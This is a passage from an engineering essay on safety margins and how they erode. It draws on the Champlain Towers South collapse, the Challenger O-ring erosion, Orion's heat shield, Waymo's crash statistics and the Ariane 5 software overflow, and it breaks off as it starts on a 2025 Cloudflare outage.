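NIST attributes most of the shortfall to the design and construction errors, without giving a percentage for each item. The floor beam from the first section shows how this can be true even though the building stood with those errors for forty years and corrosion was probably what finally brought it down. The beam needed a strength of 222 to carry a permanent load of 100 and a variable load of 50. A beam with half that strength, 111, still has a margin of 11 when it carries only the permanent load. If new paving then adds 5 to that load and corrosion takes 6% of the strength, capacity falls to 104, the load rises to 105, and the beam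 fails with nobody on it. A beam built to the full 222 would still have a capacity of about 209 after the same changes, against a full load of 155.

### Working out demand and capacity after the collapse

To find out how close the deck had been to failure, NIST had to estimate its actual loads and strengths in 2021, which differ from the values in a design code. The team calculated the demand with detailed computer models that included cracking, corrosion and the slow shrinkage and creep of concrete.

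To measure the capacity of the slab-column connections, a university laboratory built eight full-scale replicas and loaded them until they failed. Each had part of a column and a piece of slab 10 feet 6 inches square, and eight hydraulic jacks around the slab's edge applied the load. The concrete contained stone from the Miami-area source believed to have supplied the original builders. The researchers corroded the top steel in some replicas with a salt-water bath and an electric current.

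The team connected the models and the tests through critical shear crack theory, which is also the basis of the European rules on punching. According to this theory, the concrete around a column can carry less shear as the slab tilts, because tilting widens the diagonal crack. A common form of the relation is

v = 0.75 × √f / (1 + 15 × ψ × d / (16 + g)).

Here v is the shear stress the connection can carry and f is the compressive strength of the concrete, both in megapascals. The slab's rotation near the column is ψ, in radians, and g is the size of the largest stones in the concrete. g and d are in millimetres. With f = 30, d = 200 and g = 20, the connection can carry 2.24 megapascals at a rotation of 0.01 but only 1.54, or 31% less, at 0.02.

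The slab rotates more as the load rises, and the connection can carry less as the slab rotates. The connection fails where the curve of load against rotation meets the curve of capacity. If steel is missing or rusted, the slab rotates more under the same load and reaches that point sooner. NIST adjusted the capacity curve to fit its laboratory results and the degree of corrosion, and allowed for uncertainty in both curves.

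This analysis narrowed the places where the failure could have started to six connections in the pool deck. NIST chose among them using photographs and the memories of people who knew the building.

### The last three weeks

In early June 2021, a long crack appeared in a planter wall on the pool deck, and the corner where the wall met a planter box had shifted badly. A photograph taken 14 months earlier showed no damage. A nearby gate between the pool deck and the parking area jammed because one side had dropped by just under half an inch. The wall and the gate were close to column K-13.1, whose connection to the slab had one of the lowest calculated margins. NIST concludes that this connection had failed.

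About a week before the collapse the gate jammed again. One side was now about an inch lower than the other, although, according to Mitrani-Reiser and Bell (2025), in *Summary of the Champlain Towers South NCST Investigation Progress*, there had been repairs since the first time. In the garage, persistent leaks in the ceiling dried up, and water began to run down all four sides of the next column, L-13.1. The flow grew daily, and a witness noticed that the height of the ceiling around the column had changed. NIST takes this as the sign of a second punching failure. (The press release puts both failures in early June, but the fuller presentation dates the second to the middle of the month.)

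The slab did not fall after either failure. It probably sank an inch or two and was then supported by the connections around it, partly through its own bending stiffness and partly by acting as a very flat arch that pushed outward against the surrounding concrete.

The neighbouring connections had to take over the load. Suppose the columns stand in an even grid and each connection carries 100 units of load. If one connection fails and its four neighbours share its load equally, each of them carries 125. If one of those four also fails, the six connections around the pair have to carry the load of eight, or about 133 each. A real slab shares load less evenly, so some connections would have carried more. The neighbouring connections at Champlain Towers South also had the same kinds of faults as the two that had already failed.

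The deck's margin was now much smaller, but anyone parking underneath would have seen it still standing, as it had for forty years, because it could pass load sideways. The gate was better evidence of the loss. Someone had repaired it after the first drop, so the second had to be recent, and a finished concrete deck should not sink an inch in two weeks. This is easier to see in hindsight, because gates jam and garages leak in many sound buildings, and NIST assembled the sequence from interviews after the collapse.

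On the morning of 23 June, a witness saw a gap between the planter and the deck. About nine hours before the collapse, water began dripping through a crack in the garage ceiling, and the slab was lower on one side of the crack than on the other. Six hours later, the water was running like a tap. Yet when the last car drove in, nine minutes before the tower fell, nobody in the garage saw a fallen slab.

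People then heard crackling noises. At 1:16 a.m. a resident called emergency services to report what seemed to be an earthquake, and several witnesses saw that the parking deck had fallen into the garage. Others watched the pool deck collapse towards the tower one bay at a time. The tower began its final drop shortly before 1:22:17.

### A collapse without a trigger

NIST examined about two dozen ways the failure could have started and found no particular event that triggered it. Many residents had suspected the construction of 87 Park, an 18-storey building next door, where crews had driven steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet from the garage wall. People in Champlain Towers South felt the vibrations. NIST used vibration records from the construction period, along with tests and models of the soil and the building, and found that the shaking at the critical connections was too weak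 to cause damage. People can feel vibrations far below the level that harms even a fragile structure. NIST also ruled out sinkholes, foundation failure, hurricanes, vehicle impact, explosions and the roof repairs under way when the building collapsed.

The remaining explanation was slow deterioration, chiefly corrosion. The evidence is partly indirect, because the investigators recovered few bars from the most critical connections. They found moderate to heavy corrosion in bars from nearby parts of the deck, and tests by them and others showed that moderate corrosion can significantly weaken a connection. NIST calls corrosion the "most likely" final factor, which seems about as strong a claim as this evidence allows.

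A slow process such as corrosion can explain a collapse on an ordinary night, because once the margin is gone, the everyday load is enough to cause one. Concrete loaded almost to its limit can also fail after a delay, with no change in the load. This delayed failure does not explain why the deck stood for forty years, but NIST thinks it may help to explain why the deck fell on 24 June in particular, after two failed connections had raised the stresses around them.

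### How the failure spread and where it stopped

The disaster would have been much smaller if the collapse had been limited to the deck. The deck's beams and slab extended into the joints at the foot of the tower's south face, and as they fell they tore concrete out of two joints that each supported a column with 13 storeys above it. The joints were weak because they were made of the floor concrete, which was weaker than the concrete in the columns above and below, and because most of their depth lacked ties, the steel hoops that stop a column's vertical bars from bowing outward.

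Researchers at the University of Minnesota built full-scale replicas of these joints. They loaded the column with 650,000 pounds (about 2,900 kilonewtons), then broke the deck away. The joint lost strength, its vertical bars buckled and the column began to drop. In the real building, the joints seem to have held for several minutes while cracks grew.

These tests also helped to settle where the collapse began. In June, NIST (2025) had not ruled out a start in the tower, since a small movement there might have brought down the weak deck first. By September, Mitrani-Reiser and Bell reported that the replica joints, with the deck still attached, had carried more than the estimated load in the real building. The tests also counted against the theory that a basement column had shortened because its steel bars overlapped too little where they joined. To fit the timing, the damaged column would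 have had to keep supporting the tower while the deck fell, but replica columns with this fault failed explosively and lost their capacity at once.

After the two columns dropped, the columns of the middle part punched through the floors, one line after another, from south to north. The falling floors pulled the east part of the tower westward, and it began to sway. Once the middle part was gone, nothing restrained the east part. By the time its 12th floor had moved about 21 inches west, the columns near the bottom were failing.

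The collapse stopped at the west part for two reasons. Along some of the boundary, the floors met a concrete wall and tore away without bringing it down. Elsewhere the floor slab continued into the west part, but a strip of it had no steel near the top and was weak in bending. The slab broke there before the next line of columns could punch through, and its lower bars ripped out of the underside.

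That weak strip accidentally had the same effect as the limited-strength connections that Makoond's team designed into their test building. But the deck also broke away from the tower, and that break did fatal damage. A weak boundary protects the rest of a building only if it can break without ruining the columns on the other side.

### Rules against disproportionate collapse

Britain changed its building regulations in 1970 because a gas explosion at Ronan Point had caused a disproportionately large collapse. Designers of buildings with five or more storeys had to show that the loss of any one structural member would cause only local damage. If they could not, the member had to withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals (5 pounds per square inch), a figure based on gas explosions. Later codes also required steel ties through the floors and walls.

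Since 1989, the US concrete code has required some of the bottom bars in a flat slab to run continuously and pass through each column. When a slab punches, its top bars tear upward out of the thin layer of concrete above them, but bottom bars that run through the column can hold the slab up like a hammock. The design of Champlain Towers South predates this rule by about a decade.

A check that removes one support at a time might not have exposed the danger, because the deck survived the loss of its first connection and then of its second. The result of such a check also depends on the strength the engineer assumes for the neighbouring connections, and a calculation that used the bar positions on the drawings would have overestimated that strength.

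### What inspections looked for

The repairs of 1996 and 1997 dealt with rust and waterproofing, but the leaks and rust stains continued. In 2018 the engineering firm Morabito Consultants surveyed the building for the condominium association and reported that failed waterproofing had caused major structural damage to the slab below the pool deck. It urged repairs but did not warn of a collapse. Miami-Dade County required buildings to be recertified at 40 years, and the association was preparing for this when the tower fell.

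These inspections found real deterioration, but the errors that reduced the margin most were much harder to see. A slab with half the necessary strength, or with its steel in the wrong place, can look like any other. An engineer can find the first fault by recalculating the slab's strength from the drawings, and the second by using radar or drilling a few holes. The town still had the drawings, so an engineer could have done both checks while the building was in use. They would have given a rough, and probably alarming, figure for the margin.

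NIST found no records from the original construction that might have shown whether anyone checked the work. In the 2025 update, the investigators suggested that mandatory special inspections may weaken quality control if builders assume somebody else will catch their mistakes. They also asked how engineers should judge the safety of existing buildings, and NIST plans to make recommendations on this in its final report.

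A 2022 Florida law introduced "milestone" inspections for condominium buildings of three or more storeys, generally when they reach 30 years and every 10 years after that. Local authorities can require the first inspection at 25 years, for instance for buildings near salt water. An architect or engineer first inspects the building visually. A second phase follows only if there are signs of substantial structural deterioration, and the inspector then decides what testing to do.

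The state also required associations to hold enough money in reserve for major repairs. Golden reports that the resulting fees surprised some residents, and that legislators later gave associations more flexibility in how to pay.

Champlain Towers South had enough visible damage that it should have reached the second phase. A building with the same design errors but good waterproofing might not reach it, because the inspector would see little damage. The statute expressly states that a milestone inspection is not meant to determine whether the building complies with the building code.

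## The space shuttle's O-rings, whose damage was read as proof of safety

Nobody had measured how weak the pool deck at Champlain Towers South was before it fell, but engineers took the space shuttle's booster rockets apart after each flight and measured how far hot gas had burned the rubber seals. NASA managers used those measurements to argue that the seals had strength to spare. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

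### The joint and its two seals

Crews assembled each booster at the launch site by stacking four steel sections, each about 12 feet (3.7 metres) across and packed with solid fuel. The lower rim of one section slotted into a U-shaped groove in the rim of the section below. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep the burning gas inside. Heat-resistant putty protected the rings. At ignition, the gas would push on the putty and compress the air behind it, and the air would force the first ring into the gap. If that ring failed, the second would seal the joint.

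According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

The first warning came in a 1977 test, when engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The steel held, showing that the case had an adequate margin. But the two sides of the joint bent apart, although the designers had calculated that they would press together, and the gap at the first ring opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems, but engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable and recommended changing it.

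Later tests showed that the second ring might lose contact with the steel once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. In December 1982 Marshall therefore reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA granted a waiver. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### A safety factor made out of damage

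Inspectors found the first eroded ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had removed 0.053 inches of rubber. When more erosion appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this as a reason to keep flying, although the safety factor was only 1.06.

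The calculation assumed that the ring would seal first and burn afterwards. On a flight in April 1985, a ring where the nozzle joins the booster never sealed. Gas kept flowing past it, eroded 0.171 inches of the ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and then burned the second ring. In response, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, but its booster manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

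He believed that a stronger leak check would prevent a repeat. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held it. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak past a badly fitted ring, so NASA had been raising the pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings and made damage more likely even to good ones. As the test pressure in the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

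Officials made their best-known claim of a safety margin after a flight in January 1985, on which the deepest erosion reached a third of an O-ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, they concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He compared the ring to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has not fallen, but nobody would say it has a safety factor of three, because the beam was never meant to crack, just as the rings were never meant to erode.

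Nobody could calculate a real safety factor for the seal because the expected erosion was unknown. Erosion varied between flights and between joints, and engineers did not understand why. They predicted it with a curve fitted to test results, but some of those results were twice the curve's value and others were half. Erosion of a third of the O-ring's radius on one flight therefore did not rule out erosion of the full radius on the next.

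Engineers sometimes operate machines safely with known damage. An airliner can fly with a small crack, for example, if its operator knows how fast the crack grows and inspects it often enough. Feynman allowed that cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines might be manageable in this way, but he found that NASA had loosened its rules for them too. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Later NASA let blades run for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found a crack at that point. Further tests revealed cracks at 1,150 seconds.

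### The flights left out of the plot

The January 1985 launch was also the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Black soot had blown past the first ring in two field joints, and Thiokol suspected the cold. Its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates slightly apart, as the joint would move at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second, so the test had shown, seven months before the accident, that the joint's safety margin depended on warm weather.

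The evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. After NASA objected, Thiokol's management reversed that advice over the engineers' continued opposition. Their advice had seemed to conflict with the flight record. Seven earlier flights had damage in their field joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and the warmest of the seven had damage in two joints. It is hard to see any trend with temperature in those seven flights alone.

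The temperature trend is clear when the undamaged flights are included. The Rogers Commission lists 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters. All four that launched with joints colder than 65°F had field-joint damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

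The stronger leak check does not explain this. Fifteen flights, including all four cold ones, had their field joints tested at the highest pressure. Only two of the eleven warmer flights in that group had damage.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits a curve for how the chance of an event changes with some condition. For each of the six main field-joint rings, the fitted curve is

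log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T,

where p is the chance of damage and T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. This gives about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. At 31°F it predicts damage to about five of the six rings.

Damage to a ring does not destroy a shuttle unless gas also gets past the first ring and then the second, and there was little evidence about those steps. Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F, the launch-day temperature, compared with at least 2%, which is still alarming, if NASA had waited for 60°F. The launch-day estimate extrapolates to 22 degrees below any previous flight, so the exact number is not very reliable, but the lack of data at such temperatures was itself a reason to wait.

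### What 24 flights without a loss can show

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times and returned safely every time. Feynman found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If each flight independently has the same chance of loss, p, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)²⁴.

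| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

Both the engineers and the managers would have expected a clean record, so the record could hardly settle their argument. Such a record is usually summarized by a 95% upper bound on p, the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight. The bound is the value of p at which 24 safe flights would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives about 12%. For long records, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of flights, so supporting management's figure would take about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years.

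NASA had other evidence, and it supported the engineers' view. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He also noted that a system with a fairly high chance of failure will usually show trouble before it fails, as the O-rings did.

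NASA analysts later re-estimated the risk of the early flights, using what they had since learned about the shuttle's faults. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., 2011) put the risk of loss at roughly 1 in 10 for those flights and about 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. If the early figure is right, NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights without losing a shuttle. Over the whole programme, two of 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

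### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

The same arithmetic is a serious problem for software that controls aircraft. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely unlikely, and engineers commonly aim for one in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

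Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, a tester should expect to wait 114 years for one failure. If someone then changes the program because of that failure, the earlier test hours don't measure the new version's reliability.

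Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should believe after watching a system run for t hours without failing. If the person starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, the chance that the system survives another s hours is

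t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 and a 1 in 11 chance of getting through the next 10,000. By the same calculation, using flights instead of hours, the shuttle's record gave roughly even odds for the next 24 flights.

Someone who starts with good reasons to trust the system can end up much more confident. But that confidence then rests mostly on those reasons, which need evidence of their own, such as a mathematical proof, tests of each component or long experience with a very similar design. Neither paper shows that highly reliable software is impossible. Airliners have a good record with software that engineers approved largely based on how they designed and checked it. But it is hard to put a number like one in a billion on the software's chance of failure before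 it has flown.

### Why people accept a run of good luck as evidence

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years on the shuttle records, described a "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found something the design did not allow for, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. The next finding was slightly worse, but close to something they had already accepted. People mostly followed NASA's procedures at each step, so nobody felt they were breaking a rule. Vaughan rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly gambled with lives.

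Vaughan's account fits the erosion from 1981 to 1985 well, but it fits the evening before the launch less well. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's explanation substituted culture for power. He argued that the engineers saw the danger and managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission's record gives him some support, since it includes engineers whose standards had not drifted. Marshall engineers had called the joint unacceptable in the 1970s, and in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his management in writing that a field joint could fail with loss of life.

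Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers look hardest at the deviations that came before a disaster. Engineers on every complex programme accept thousands of small deviations, most of them harmless. The term "normalisation of deviance" describes well how deviations come to be accepted, but it does little to help an engineer decide which accepted deviation to worry about today.

Jens Rasmussen offered a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation in a space with three edges: going broke, overworking its staff, and having an accident. Managers move it away from the first edge by cutting costs, and workers move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both move it towards the third. People feel money and workload every day, but they often cannot see where the accident edge lies, especially when a system has several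 layers of protection, such as the shuttle's second O-ring, and losing one has no visible effect. Rasmussen's picture is hard to test because nobody can measure the distance to the edge in advance, but it explains why a safe record can make the next cost cut look reasonable.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this psychology in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including students, NASA staff and contractors, judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a near miss, in which a fault did no serious harm only because of where the craft happened to be relative to the sun. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and much better than after the failure.

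In another experiment, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive through a dust storm. All of them were given the same probability of serious damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with a small minority of the others. They still accepted the stated probability, but it felt less dangerous to them. The scenarios were invented and nothing was at stake, so the effect could be quite different in size in a real launch meeting.

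### Orion's heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022. The Orion capsule's heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, which is designed to char and wear away smoothly during re-entry. On this flight, pieces broke off instead. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported unexpected loss of material at more than 100 places and called it a significant risk to a crew.

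The structure behind the shield reached only 160°F, and its limit was 500°F. That is again a factor of about three, and on its own it would be no better evidence of safety than the O-ring figure, because NASA's models had not predicted the damage. But NASA also investigated the cause. *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) describes how engineers reproduced the cracking in ground tests and traced it to gas that could not escape through the Avcoat. The original shield also provided a comparison, because its more permeable parts had not lost material in the same way, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

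NASA kept the existing shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, but planned a steeper descent that would cut the heating from 14 minutes to 8. Engineers also tested what would happen if the shield lost large pieces of Avcoat, by exposing the structure under it to intense heat for up to ten minutes. They concluded that the crew would survive.

In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, argued that NASA's tool for predicting cracks relied on samples 4 to 6 inches wide and could not predict how pieces would break off a curved shield 16.5 feet across. He also wrote that 40% to 45% of the medium and large pieces had come off in the first four minutes of the Artemis I re-entry. This was a serious objection because, as Berger reports, the new descent would be much like the old one for the first two and a half minutes. Danny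 Olivas, another former astronaut, had said he would be reluctant to fly, but changed his mind after questioning NASA's engineers in January 2026. He still called the shield a "deviant heat shield" in an interview that KEYT carried.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and brought its four astronauts home safely. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, said inspectors had found about nine places where the heat shield had lost material, according to a report reprinted by the German spaceflight page *Raumfahrt*. A longer analysis by NASA (2026), published in October, confirmed that the shield had performed as expected.

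The safe return alone is weak evidence of safety. By the method used for the shuttle's 24 flights, one success gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the probability of failure. The count of damaged places is much better evidence, because NASA had predicted before the flight that the new descent would reduce the damage, and it fell by about 90%. Camarda expected the change to do little, and he seems to have been wrong. His complaint that nobody can calculate when a large piece will break off still stands, since one good result does not validate a model for other descents. The next mission will use a more permeable shield, which should remove the cause of the cracking but will also differ from the design that flew.

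### Waymo's 270 million miles

The driverless taxi company Waymo has a far longer record than the shuttle or Orion. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Human drivers would have had many hundreds of injury crashes over that distance, so luck cannot explain the gap. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic, but a modest error in that choice would not remove the difference.

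Deaths are much rarer, so the record provides less evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Miles driven are the wrong measure of how well a driverless car handles unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

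These events do not contradict the 82%. A car can be very good at ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all of the 270 million miles, and still handle a police roadblock on a freeway badly. Evidence about roadblocks depends on how many the cars have met. If they had passed 30 without trouble, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be about 10% per roadblock, regardless of how many miles they had driven in between. Testers can gather that evidence much faster by staging closures and roadblocks with different cones, signs and police cars than by waiting for the cars to come across them. Staged tests would not cover situations that nobody thinks to stage.

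The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the freeway errors were minor. A car that enters a closed lane may hit no one only because no worker is standing there.

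## The Ariane 5 software limit that was safe only for the previous rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana with four scientific satellites and broke up about half a minute later. The failure came from software that had flown many times without trouble on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The software had worked because of how Ariane 4 flew, and Ariane 5 flew differently. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimated that the failure cost about 370 million dollars and delayed the programme by a year.

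### How one number destroyed the rocket

Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, a unit whose laser gyroscopes and accelerometers measured the rocket's angle and movement. The unit sent these measurements to the main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to keep the rocket on course. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one running alongside as a backup.

The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that aligns the sensors while the rocket stands on the launch pad. In both units this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. It calculated the horizontal bias, a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a far smaller range, from −32,768 to 32,767.

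About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias in the backup unit went above that range and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to respond to any software error by signalling the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and began sending diagnostic data. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already shut down. It treated the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles fully to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees out of line with the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

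The oversized number was probably harmless in itself, because nothing in flight needed the alignment function. The shutdown was fatal because a stopped unit cannot work out its orientation again in mid-air. The designers had assumed that an error meant a broken part, in which case switching to a spare is sensible. Neither unit was broken, but both ran the same program on the same flight, so they suffered a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason.

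### The margin that engineers thought they had

The engineers had checked every operation that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Protection uses processor time, and the project wanted to keep the processor's load below 80%. Spare processor time is itself a safety margin, as Regehr pointed out, and the team preserved it by omitting checks that seemed unnecessary.

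The board published no values for the horizontal bias, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose the bias on Ariane 4 grew by 220 every second after lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so its bias would grow by 1,100 every second.

| Seconds after lift-off | Bias on Ariane 4 | Bias on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 22,000 |
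| 30 | 6,600 | 33,000 |
| 40 | 8,800 | 44,000 |

The capacity is 32,767 in both columns. On Ariane 4 the highest demand is 8,800, which gives a safety factor of 3.7. A 20% faster trajectory would raise the demand to 10,560, still well below the capacity. On Ariane 5 the bias exceeds the capacity just before 30 seconds.

The board agreed with the designers that Ariane 4 had an adequate margin, but it found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables. It concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off.

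### Why the limit stayed hidden

The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of a feature designed for earlier Ariane rockets, which let controllers stop the countdown in its last few seconds and restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that worked. That is often good judgement, since any change can introduce new errors. But keeping the feature meant that a function with no purpose in flight could still stop a unit the rocket needed to fly.

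The reason for leaving three variables unprotected did not appear in the source code, and outside reviewers had little chance of finding it among the project's many documents. The companies involved had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test the unit against that trajectory.

The supplier tested the real unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but did not include the new rocket's trajectory. Elsewhere, engineers ran many simulations of complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. They had originally planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the artificial sensor signals would not be precise enough and partly because they considered the units fully qualified already.

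After the loss, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software on a computer with the flight's trajectory data. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test would also have exposed it if engineers had fed the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation.

### Specification, reuse or testing

The board blamed errors in the specification and design of the software. Other engineers soon disagreed about what kind of mistake this was, and each diagnosis leads to a different remedy.

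Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the failure a "reuse specification error". They defended the decision to leave the variable unchecked, because the reasoning behind it held for Ariane 4. They objected that the limit appeared in an obscure document and not in the code. They recommended that programmers write each routine's requirements into the routine itself, in this case that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. Anyone who reuses the routine then has to show that the new inputs satisfy the requirement. They thought this would probably have prevented the loss.

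Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted that a written requirement would have exposed the fault. A reviewer who found the requirement would have had to compare it with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project had deliberately left out of the specification. He also found two mistakes in Jézéquel and Meyer's sample requirement. It applied to a number that was already an integer, although the failure happened during the conversion to an integer, and it would have accepted any negative number, however large. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but they support his point that people can get written assumptions wrong, just as they can code. Garlington favoured testing the whole system, which would have caught the fault without any change to the code.

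Le Lann thought it was a mistake to blame the software at all. The range of the horizontal bias follows from the physics of the flight, which programmers do not decide. If the manufacturer had built the same 16-bit conversion as an electronic circuit, the rocket would have failed the same way. He thought the engineers responsible for the whole system should have asked flight specialists for Ariane 5's range of velocities and sized the variable to fit.

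In *Ariane 5* (1997), Nuseibeh noted that each profession had its own explanation for the failure. For example, programmers saw a programming error and test engineers saw poor testing. He accepted all of these explanations and added that nobody had reviewed a risky decision when the requirements changed. The decision had been correct when the engineers made it.

These explanations are mostly compatible, because they identify different points where someone could have prevented the failure. The case for testing has the best evidence, since investigators reproduced the fault. A written limit would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the new trajectory. Still, the engineers who dropped the real units from the simulations in 1992 believed those units were fully qualified, and a clear statement that the software was safe only for Ariane 4 trajectories might have changed their minds.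 The board wanted suppliers to declare such restrictions for every critical device, and wanted complete simulations before every mission.

A mathematical proof depends on the stated conditions too. After the loss, a team from the French research institute INRIA designed a program to find such overflows automatically, which later became the commercial tool PolySpace. Tools of this kind calculate the values that each variable could take for all inputs within a given range, without running the program. *Verification of Control System Software* (Monniaux and Miné, 2019) reports that one such tool, Astrée, analysed the flight-control code of the Airbus A380 in 14 hours without a false alarm. A tool like this would have proved the conversion safe if engineers had specified a horizontal bias between 0 and 8,800, but would have flagged it for a range of 0 to 44,000. The proof for the smaller range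 would be correct, but it would not have protected Ariane 5, where the bias could exceed that range.

### Cloudflare's limit of 200 features

On 18 November 2025, a system at Cloudflare also failed when its input exceeded a fixed limit. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. From about 11:20 until 14:30 UTC, many people who tried to reach its customers' sites saw an error page.

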